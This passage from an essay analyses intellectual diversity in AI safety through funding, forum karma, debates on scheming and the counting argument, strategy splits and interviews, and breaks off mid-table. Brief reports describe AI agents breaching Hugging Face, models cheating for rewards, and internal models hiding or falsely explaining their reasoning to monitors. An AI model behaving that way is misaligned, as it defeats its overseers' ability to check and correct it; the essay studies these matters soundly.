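Existing funders have begun to spend more in anticipation of the next wave of funding. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which developed much of the research on AI control. That is more than Redwood received from the same funder in 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined. Redwood also investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, which involved rogue AI agents. Groups like Redwood are supposed to check on AI companies, but their next wave of funding depends on how well those companies do on the stock market.

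Some work that Good Ventures stopped funding may benefit too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend on one funder. He expected considerable new support for animal causes and thought mid-sized donors would be important. His group doesn't work on AI safety, but small programmes on digital minds or abstract theory could also gain from a wider range of funders, since one interested donor can sustain a very small agenda.

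Whether funding becomes more diverse depends on how the new donors choose what to fund. Suppose Anthropic's staff gave $1 billion to AI safety on top of the $763.6 million. If they all followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations, the concentration index would rise from 0.150 to 0.463, the equivalent of 2.2 equal-sized funders. If 100 employees each gave $10 million according to their own judgment, it would fall to 0.031, the equivalent of 32. But these 100 donors would all have worked for the same company and probably have read many of the same writers, so they might still choose similar projects. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

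## Forum records: how dissenting views are received

Forum records show how colleagues respond when someone first presents an unpopular idea, an earlier stage than the funding decisions in grant records. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), people who argued that others exaggerate the danger of AI have often received good scores and long, detailed replies, including during the conflict with accelerationists. The main worrying sign is that sceptical posts on LessWrong have scored lower since 2024. However, votes are poor evidence about people who have stopped posting or never started.

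### How the forums sort posts

LessWrong and the EA Forum run on the same software. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, with either a normal or a "strong" vote, and the total, called karma, affects how prominently each one appears. Votes from people who have earned a lot of karma count for more, especially their strong votes.

Weighted voting can give a low score to a view that most voters like. If 30 newcomers each add one point to a post and five established members each cast a strong vote worth eight points against it, the post scores 30 − 40 = −10, although 30 of the 35 voters liked it. Weighting can also protect dissent, because five tolerant established members could outvote a crowd of newcomers who disliked a post.

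In June 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to all new comments. Readers now vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, and only the first vote affects its position. This should help dissenters, since readers can disagree with a comment without pushing it down the page. It also makes comparisons over time harder, because the change came a month after e/acc began. If dissenters' comments have scored better since then, the new voting system may be the reason.

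Moderators check new users' first contributions, and LessWrong limits how often people can post after readers have voted them down. Its moderators became stricter in spring 2023, when public interest in AI brought many new users. A critic whose first comments are rejected or voted down may give up, though the same rules also reduce the spam that serious critics have to compete with.

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post there directly, and other people's writing appears only if someone promotes it from LessWrong. One LessWrong user complained that the threshold was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum. Anyone who measures the field from Alignment Forum posts, as Kirchner and colleagues partly did, will therefore miss some critics.

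### "AI is easy to control"

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, are a good test of how the forums treat dissent, because they know the safety community's arguments well and reach conclusions that accelerationists would welcome. In March 2023 Pope wrote a long reply to a podcast where Yudkowsky called human extinction nearly certain. The reply has 363 points and 233 comments in LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism*, a list of posts that challenge the case for catastrophe. Yudkowsky offered to answer one point of Pope's choosing, which annoyed some readers. One of them thought Pope compared well with e/acc supporters on Twitter, and said it was easier to pick on them, since nobody could persuade them, than to answer a critic who had done the reading.

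Belrose and Pope published "AI is easy to control" in late 2023, soon after Andreessen's manifesto and the crisis at OpenAI. They put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued mainly that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person. Developers can adjust its internal connections directly, choose everything it sees, repeat an experiment many times and restore an earlier version. Each generation of controllable systems could then help control the next.

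In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) disagreed with the essay. A person lying in bed can work out something new about string theory without outside input, and he expected future AI systems to be able to do the same, so controlling what they see might not control what they think. But he also welcomed the essay as a substantive argument, in contrast to the "ad hominem vibes-based drivel" he saw spreading on both sides.

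Belrose answered in the comments that developers could interrupt a system's reasoning, make it explain itself in plain language or return it to an earlier state. Her comment has 18 karma and an agreement score of −57, so readers evidently thought it was worth reading but wrong. If the forum had only one kind of vote, many of them might have downvoted the comment enough to hide it. It also appears on the Alignment Forum, so the membership rule did not keep it out.

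In a comment with 22 points, Sam Marks accepted several of Belrose and Pope's claims, including that evolution is a misleading guide to how AI training works, but doubted that their optimism would hold for systems much smarter than people. If human judges reward answers that look good, a capable system may learn to fool the judges, or to care about the button that delivers the reward. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* makes a related objection to relying on tests of behaviour. Someone who bred squirrels to reproduce well could not be sure that much cleverer squirrels wouldn't invent birth control. Both objections concern how AI systems learn, not whose side Belrose and Pope were on.

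### The counting argument

In February 2024, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) caused a bigger dispute by attacking a common reason for expecting AI systems to scheme, meaning to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described the reasoning in a report. On this reasoning, only a few specific goals would make a system behave well honestly, but almost any goal could lead a clever system to fake good behaviour, since faking would help it survive training and pursue that goal later. The argument's conclusion is that possible schemers outnumber honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

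Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning "proves" something false. Take a neural network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of rules that get all 992 examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Nearly all of these rules give nonsense for sums outside the training examples. If training picked among them at random, the network would memorise the examples and learn nothing about addition. Real networks do learn to add, so training must strongly favour some rules over others, and counting the bad possibilities is little help in predicting which one training will find. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

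The post has 111 points and 200 comments on LessWrong, and 84 points on the EA Forum. The table shows scores for some of the EA Forum replies.

| Commenter | Karma | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | 51 | The counting argument is weak, but the title and the 0.1 percent go too far |
| Joe Carlsmith | 37 | Criticism of this kind is valuable, but the post leaves out other arguments for scheming |
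| Evan Hubinger | 27 | A basic mathematical mistake makes the whole argument fail |
| Linch | 25 | Hardly any other title on the forum uses the phrase "no evidence" |
| Nora Belrose, answering Barnett | 1 | "No evidence" is a fair description of a negligible amount |

Carlsmith wrote that it would be "super good news" if the arguments for scheming were all bogus. He then gave an example to show why their failure in one case might not matter in another. In it, Bob eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, reveals little about where he eats. Likewise, networks that avoid memorising their training examples might still scheme.

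Hubinger thought Belrose and Pope should have counted networks instead of rules. A network can represent a simple rule in many more ways than a complicated one, because the parts it doesn't need can take any value. Counting networks therefore correctly predicts that they will learn to add. On LessWrong he wrote that their post read as if they had not understood the argument, and another researcher accused him of misrepresenting them. Although the exchange was heated, it was about competence rather than allegiance to a faction.

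*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* has continued to influence people who care about AI safety. Will Howard highlighted it on the EA Forum in October 2024 and said it had been a turning point in his thinking. Open Philanthropy linked to it in a 2025 list of technical safety research the organization wanted to fund. In a later LessWrong review, one reader first gave the post "a very grudging +9", then cut this to +1 because of an objection from Byrnes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) returned to the question more than two years after the original post.

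A dissenting argument that colleagues examine closely for two years remains part of the debate. But facing 200 comments, many of them critical and most from people who know the subject, takes stamina. A less confident author might find that as discouraging as open hostility.

### Mechanize

The dispute over Mechanize was more about which side people were on. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu announced the company, which aims to automate all work. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and had received money from safety donors. Critics complained that the founders were using knowledge gained with that money to speed up the technology the donors feared.

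That objection would stand even if all the founders' arguments about AI risk were correct. It resembles the reaction of people in the experiments who judged a colleague more harshly for leaning towards the other side. But besides expressing an opinion, the founders had started a business that safety advocates thought would cause harm. A community can object when its members start such a business and still welcome every argument for faster AI.

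Barnett's posts on the EA Forum allow a rough comparison of how his views were received before and after he started Mechanize. He was already sceptical of AI extinction risk before then, and his comment on Belrose and Pope's post scored higher than Carlsmith's. The EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* list, which is similar to LessWrong's, shows 65 points for his April 2024 post on the moral value of misaligned AI systems. It shows 64 for "Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI", which he posted in January 2026, nine months after the company's launch. Two posts can't establish much, but starting an accelerationist company evidently did not make his arguments unwelcome there.

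In November 2025, the founders set out their case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They said they wanted to engage with their critics but could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". If the conflict had forced the community into one doctrine, its opponents should have had less trouble finding it. Another user reposted the essay on the EA Forum, where it has 108 points and 91 comments. One commenter objected to the demand for empirical evidence, which Yudkowsky had answered years earlier in his writing on reasoning. This dispute is about standards of evidence and would have been the same if the essay had come from a university.

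The essay drew less attention on LessWrong, where readers could miss it without anyone voting it down. In *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*, McAleese called it a high-quality critique and said he had not seen anyone share or discuss it on LessWrong. He also summarized its main points: training can adjust each of a network's parameters precisely, which evolution cannot do with a genome, and the misbehaviour of current AI systems looks human rather than alien.

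People on the EA Forum also disagreed about who belonged in the movement. One commenter had no objection to Mechanize's founders calling themselves effective altruists, because the movement is about using evidence to do good and does not require everyone to reach the same conclusion. Another said that many effective altruists saw campaigners for a pause as fringe, and that one of them, Holly Elmore, often broke the community's rules of discussion. A third pointed out that Elmore had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written one of the forum's most influential posts. The asymmetry prediction implies the opposite pattern, with more tolerance for Elmore than for Mechanize. Elmore's posts still do well on the forum. One from May 2025, which argued against waiting for an AI disaster to change people's minds, has 128 points.

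### Criticism that readers liked

Some of LessWrong's most popular posts of 2024 criticized the AI safety field. Andrew Critch argued that technical safety research does not make the world safer without a view of how society will use it, in a post that has 368 points. John Wentworth's "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem" accuses most researchers of avoiding the hard problems and has 324 points.

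Both authors thought the field was doing too little about the danger or working on the wrong parts of it. Posts that year arguing that the danger was smaller scored lower. The highest-scoring of these, with 173 points, was *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), in which the alignment researcher Alex Turner quoted from a draft of Belrose and Pope's post. Sceptics had done better in earlier years, as shown in this table of the highest-scoring post on LessWrong's list for each year.

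| Year | Post | Author | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case | Katja Grace | 375 |
| 2023 | My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" | Quintin Pope | 363 |
| 2024 | Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong | Alex Turner | 173 |
| 2025 | Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Nina Panickssery | 43 |

The decline fits the asymmetry prediction, but there are other explanations. The list depends on users to label posts, so it may leave out recent ones. Grace and Pope also answered the whole case for catastrophe at length, while later authors often took on one argument or one book. AI systems had become much more capable by 2025, which may have made scepticism harder to defend. Some sceptics may also have moved to their own newsletters, where their posts earn no karma.

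Readers do not seem to have turned against the older posts. LessWrong's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier version of the same list, shows the scores as they stood at some point after March 2024. Of the ten posts that now score highest, seven have gained points since then, two have stayed the same and one has lost 18 points. Belrose and Pope's post went from 99 to 111.

There is no similar decline on the EA Forum. James Fodor has posted sceptical pieces there since 2018, so his record at least allows a comparison over time with the same author.

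| Date | Fodor's subject | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in five parts | 3 to 22 each |
| May 2020 | Risks from AI and pandemics in *The Precipice* | 111 |
| August 2022 | AI takeover scenarios | 53 |
| February 2025 | Benchmarks as a measure of reasoning | 12 |
| May 2025 | Doubts about human-level AI by 2030 | 134 |
| April 2026 | Credulous AI hype | 51 |

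His scores vary widely by subject and show no downward trend. His best result came in May 2025, after federal policy had turned towards accelerationists. The next month another regular sceptic, titotal, got 286 points for a 40-minute critique of the forecasting models behind the AI 2027 scenario. EA Forum readers have continued to upvote detailed criticism, even when it helps people who say there is no hurry.

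The difference between the two forums could reflect their readers' interests. The EA Forum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI, so many of its readers are less committed to one view of AI. Coser would expect such a group to tolerate disagreement better than one whose members are wholly committed to a single cause.

### Too uniform or too sectarian?

Complaints that AI safety researchers think alike are older than the conflict. In 2020 a contributor to the EA Forum argued that newcomers were expected to understand all of *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky before anyone would take them seriously. The contributor warned that people who all start from the same few texts are likely to make the same mistakes. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had pointed out one example, an old confusion between the jump from today's AI to human-level AI and the jump from there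 to something far more capable.

Some readers disputed the premise. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI said he began working on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and without liking the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Another commenter pointed out that many active researchers accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written. This discussion took place about two years before the first e/acc tweet, so accelerationists cannot have caused any uniformity the participants saw.

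A LessWrong user made nearly the opposite complaint in *Hot take* (2024), arguing that the safety movement was "way too sectarian" because each group cared more about its own purity than about influence. The user's examples were researchers who left OpenAI on principle, including Anthropic's founders, and a proposal to blacklist anyone involved in Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The user thought safety researchers should stay inside the biggest companies, which had the computing power, and hold back their warnings until dangerous AI was much closer.

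The post scored badly, and one commenter said it didn't deserve negative karma. The commenter blamed the voting system, because posts had no separate agreement vote and readers who disagreed could only downvote the whole post. This is a weakness in the forum's protection of dissent, because people introduce new ideas in posts.

The replies mostly dealt with facts. The user had claimed that METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had achieved little since its founder left OpenAI. A Google DeepMind employee replied that METR had influenced him. The user had also called a $30 million grant "paltry". Another commenter noted that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so the grant would have covered nearly a year of OpenAI's spending. Readers also had good reason to doubt other parts of the post, such as its prediction that Anthropic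 would lose relevance for lack of computing power. By late 2026 the company was worth more than a trillion dollars.

The commenter who objected to the negative karma also said that opinion in the safety community was at least as varied as in AI research generally, because AI researchers had converged on one very successful technology while safety researchers had no comparable success to agree on. If so, a low score for one complaint about sects is weak evidence of conformity. Neither side's arguments depended on accelerationists, since the dispute was about whether to work with AI companies.

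### What the votes leave out

A few well-documented posts can show that dissent was possible, but not how common it was or whether the conflict changed it. The most important people missing from the records are those who left or never posted. Suppose ten sceptics write for a forum, and five usually get 100 points per post while the other five usually get 10. The average is 55. If the five with low scores stop posting, the average rises to 100 and the forum looks more welcoming, although it has lost half its sceptics. Academics who avoid the forums for other reasons would be missing from both averages.

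The cases in this section also have a selection problem. Belrose, Pope and Barnett were already known to many readers, and people remember arguments that were unusually good or fierce. A fairer study would collect every sceptical post by a first-time author before and after 2022, record how often each author posted again, and sort replies by whether they addressed the argument or the author's allies. On X, counts of who replies to whom could show how hostile safety and e/acc accounts are to each other, but not whether a safety researcher decided against posting.

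LessWrong users have suggested a way to separate quality from side. X's Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts, looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its model predicts a reader's rating as

μ + u + n + ab

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous the reader is and n is how much readers of all kinds like the note. The last term multiplies the reader's position a on the main line of disagreement by the note's position b. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

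Applying this model to forum posts could show whether readers' positions explained more of their votes after the conflict intensified. If they did, and if sceptical posts lost points mainly through the model's last term, LessWrong's lower scores would look more like factional voting than a fall in quality. Outsiders can't currently run this test because only the voter and LessWrong's administrators can see how someone voted.

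## Splits over strategy inside the safety camp

The safety camp remained divided over strategy as the conflict grew. Some groups want a worldwide halt to frontier development, Anthropic builds frontier models in the hope of making them safe, and others want technical research with modest regulation. They argue about this openly and sometimes bitterly. But most of them believe superhuman AI could kill everyone, so they think more alike than their strategies suggest.

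### Stopping or pausing development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed strategy most sharply. For most of its history, it tried to work out how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) said that this research had gone far too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere. It now considers an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier research, so it concentrates on persuading officials and the public.

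MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before e/acc existed, and turned to governance and public argument in 2023. Its leaders had lost hope in the technical work and found politicians more receptive than they expected, and neither reason involves accelerationists. One colleague publicly disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best.

Yudkowsky and Soares made MIRI's case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't precisely choose a system's goals or reliably check them. A system much smarter than people could hide its goals until nobody could stop it, and developers would not get a second attempt. MIRI's researchers compared four ways the world might govern AI, and *Announcing* (2026) reports that only a halt avoided an unacceptably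 large risk of catastrophe.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a binding treaty, but tries to get one by organising voters. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she couldn't act without public support. They think that policy experts already brief politicians well, but that politicians lack a reason to spend political capital on the advice. PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries. Its London protest drew 300 people, which it says is a record for an AI safety protest.

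Da Rui and Fournes also argue that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one. Like members of any mass campaign, PauseAI's members therefore have a reason to say the same thing in public, whoever their opponents are, even if they privately disagree about the details.

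Some people in the safety camp want to slow AI development but not stop it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports. The group assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it.

### The dispute over Anthropic

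Anthropic's founders reasoned that somebody would build very powerful AI whether or not they did. In their view, a company that takes the danger seriously can study the most capable systems, show rivals that precautions are affordable and speak to governments with authority. Critics reply that one more strong competitor speeds up the race, and that every company can use the others as an excuse.

Both sides can find evidence in a dispute from early 2026. After Anthropic refused on safety grounds to give the US Defense Department what it wanted, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic stuck to a principle even though doing so hurt the company, as its defenders would expect. But the department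 quickly found another supplier, which supports the critics' view that one careful company can't restrain the rest.

Anthropic's public position has also shifted. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that transparency was no longer enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasts this warning with the company's plans to go public. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow down.

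That same month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune (2026) article quotes a researcher, Marks, as saying that more senior employees were more worried. In his view, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, although nobody has a reliable way to align these systems.

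Despite the dispute, Anthropic's critics still use the company's statements. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, MIRI shared the statement with its readers and urged them to ask their representatives to support an international halt.

### Modest regulation and d/acc

Much technical safety work assumes that companies will keep building AI. Researchers who work on AI control, for example, can support laws such as New York's RAISE Act without believing that a worldwide halt is possible or even desirable.

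Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took ideas from both camps. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he published the essay "My techno-optimism", which proposed "d/acc". The d stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin agrees with accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm, and with safety researchers that superhuman AI could end humanity. He also fears that strict control of AI would put too much power in a few hands.

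His answer is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and fact-checking tools like Community Notes. In January 2025 he also proposed legal liability for harm from AI. Few accelerationists would accept his suggested last resort, which is to give the world a way to cut its industrial-scale computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

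The survival of d/acc shows that people have not fully sorted into two camps, but it has no membership to count, so we can't use it to estimate how many people hold mixed views.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a much bigger demand than in earlier statements. The institute described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In its AI Safety Newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute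 has since counted 134,015 signatures.

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement that called preventing extinction a global priority. None of them had signed the 2025 statement when it came out. The 2023 statement didn't commit their companies to anything, but the 2025 statement called for a ban on something they were trying to build. Their absence is therefore better evidence of commercial interest than of a split over doctrine.

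The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was happy that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be happy about it. He writes that opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause, when most did not. Simpson and colleagues described this tactic of tying moderates to radicals. The tactic didn't push Mowshowitz towards moderation, since he signed the 2025 statement.

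Soares also signed, although he would have written it differently. He wanted to avoid the narcissism of small differences, or quarrels between people who agree on nearly everything. Simmel would recognise this as closing ranks. But Soares was open about his reservations, so his signature did not mean he agreed on everything.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing such a ban would require a global body with enormous power. He also couldn't see how existing research would continue if developers had to prove safety first. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour was far easier to regulate, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence is. Mowshowitz called Ball a worthy opponent and discussed his objections at length.

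Mowshowitz also describes pressure to keep quiet. Some people argue that loud warnings will turn AI into a partisan issue, so safety advocates should work only on small improvements. He agrees that polarisation is dangerous but rejects the advice. His account shows that the conflict gives people a reason to censor themselves, but it is poor evidence of how many have done so, since he publicly refused.

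### Staff who think their own models are too dangerous

By November 2026, employees within Anthropic and OpenAI were also divided over whether to stop training new models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who know about the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want to stop training new models entirely.

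Their worries are technical. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring it, or disguise it with a false explanation.

Staff are also debating whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic already does this with at least one model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used the unreleased model heavily for coding and data generation. A company spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes control or helps build a more dangerous successor.

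The experiments in which people stood by their own deviant group are a poor guide to the AI companies, where some employees have criticised the pace of development under their own names. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down", as quoted on Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Mills doesn't say what share of employees agree, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

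Opinion inside the companies therefore seems to have moved towards slowing down, but accelerationists probably did not cause the shift. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that thinking inside the labs changed after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. If people agree more because of that incident, they are learning from evidence.

### New allies on the right and in the unions

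The signatories of the 2025 statement included Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March, lists more than 40 organisations as endorsers. They include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it, as did groups closer to the AI ethics community, such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

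Another coalition, Irreplaceable, called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 to demand a freeze on AI. It listed National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Women's March as partners. On its page, the coalition quotes safety researchers on extinction, then objects to job losses, climate damage and surveillance. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

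These alliances fit the theory that threats bring different groups together. The attempt to ban state AI laws threatened unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups at once. But a nurses' union has its own reasons to worry about automation, and public anger about data centres would have made AI a good target for campaigners even without the proposed ban.

The alliances have broadened the safety camp's politics much more than its research. A safety researcher can endorse a declaration without studying jobs, and a union can do so without studying alignment. MIRI started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. It said it hoped the broader coverage would make readers who don't think about extinction more willing to hear its views on the subject. The added topics therefore serve the same conclusion. Joint papers, or a research grant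 from a union, would be better evidence that allies had changed what safety researchers study.

Some safety groups also limit whom they will work with. Da Rui and Fournes are wary of the anti-AI movement because they see inflammatory language and occasional violence in it, and they refuse to ally with groups they expect to encourage violence.

### Are radicals treated better than moderates?

The experiments on deviants predict harsher treatment for members who lean towards the opponent, and the hostility towards Anthropic seems to fit. But critics mostly attack Anthropic for building frontier models, which they would object to even if there were no accelerationists. The reaction to Mechanize was ambiguous in the same way. Safety advocates were also complaining about AI companies before 2022, and nobody has measured whether hostility towards the companies has grown faster than hostility towards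 radicals.

Money shows the reverse pattern, as the theory of cautious patrons predicts.

| Organisation | Strategy | Money |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Mass movement for a pause | Under $600,000 in its first three years |
| MIRI | Halt by treaty | $5.6 million of projected spending in 2024 |
| Redwood Research | Technical work on control | $36 million from Coefficient Giving, reported in 2026 |

One funder gave Redwood about 60 times as much as PauseAI had raised in total. According to Fournes, PauseAI expected in mid-2026 to run out of money in October, until a donation gave it about two more months. MIRI said it didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund campaigning.

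This doesn't prove that funders are afraid of radicals. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that many people in AI safety doubt that public opinion can change a decision like this, or that anyone could build a movement quickly enough. A funder who shares these doubts would refuse to fund PauseAI even if its demands embarrassed nobody. Redwood also has to pay for computing power and engineers with high salaries, whereas PauseAI relies on volunteers.

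### Do different strategies produce different research?

After MIRI changed its mission, it announced in mid-2024 that its agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce results in time. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no new funding.

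A commenter on the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time would not fund the research that time was meant for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad agent foundations work existed, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in that work to support it themselves. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking to the team, decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation that had given up on their approach. A third thought the separation might help the researchers find donors who rejected MIRI's politics.

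MIRI's new strategy also led to new research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published an agenda on how governments could build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. According to its website, the team later studied how much computing power should trigger restrictions and how treaty members could detect secret projects. The field gained questions similar to those in arms control and lost some support for a kind of mathematics that few other people study. Whether that made the field more diverse depends on how large the distances between agendas turn out to be.

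The table matches each strategy to the research that serves it most directly.

| Strategy | Political aim | Most useful research |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | An enforceable treaty | Limits on computing power, detection of secret projects |
| Build to make safe | Careful companies at the frontier, under binding rules | Alignment, interpretability, tests of new models |
| Technical work with modest regulation | Safety plans and outside testing | Control, evaluations, interpretability |
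| d/acc | Faster progress on defences | Secure software, protection against pandemics |

The middle two strategies need similar research, and that research dominates the 2025 review of technical agendas. The other two add variety mainly in governance and in fields outside AI safety. A person's politics is also a poor predictor of their work. Gao wants AI development to slow down but does alignment research at OpenAI, and a colleague who opposed any pause could work on the same problem. The camp can therefore argue vigorously about strategy while most of its technical researchers study similar things.

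### Shared premises

Someone could reply that these groups are all one school and disagree only about tactics. MIRI, PauseAI and many people at Anthropic believe that superhuman AI may arrive soon, that it could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to control it.

The reply is mostly right about the premises, but small differences in belief can justify opposite strategies. In an invented example, two researchers agree that a careless company will build superhuman AI unless someone intervenes. The first thinks this would carry a 95 percent risk of extinction, and that a careful company couldn't reduce it. The second thinks the risk is 20 percent and that a careful company would halve it. Both think a campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning a permanent halt, which would remove the risk.

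| Researcher | Risk if nobody acts | Risk with a careful company | Risk with a campaign for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 95% | 90.25% |
| Second | 20% | 10% | 19% |

The first researcher should campaign and the second should join the company. The second would have to reconsider if the company also sped up the race. If its presence doubled the risk from 20 to 40 percent and its precautions then halved it, there would be no net reduction. Much of the dispute over Anthropic is over how much a careful developer helps and how much it accelerates everyone else, and nobody can measure either well.

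So the strategies reflect real intellectual disagreement, but over a narrow range of questions. None of the main organisations in this dispute represents people who think extinction is very unlikely, partly because such people have less reason to found a safety organisation. Belrose and Pope, who put the risk at about 1 percent, argued their case as individual researchers. The new allies bring quite different premises about work, faith and power, but so far they have joined the campaigns and not the research.

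## Interviews and surveys of researchers

AI safety researchers complain that their colleagues think too much alike. In interviews, they blame deference to a few famous thinkers, a small group of funders and friends, employers who vet publications, and methodological habits. Hardly anyone blames conflict with accelerationists, but most of the interviewers didn't ask about it, which weakens the evidence that the conflict doesn't narrow researchers' thinking.

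### What insiders thought had gone wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, a period that included the pause letter, Andreessen's manifesto and the crisis at OpenAI. McLean asked how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made.

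The experts disagreed more than McLean expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, while two rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it.

McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so some of this disagreement comes from how they were selected. But nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacked one end of the range of opinion. Everyone interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, though one of them, Nora Belrose, thinks AI will be easy to control.

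The table shows how many people raised each complaint. The others did not necessarily disagree, because many topics never came up in their interviews.

| Complaint about the AI safety community | People who raised it |
|---|---|
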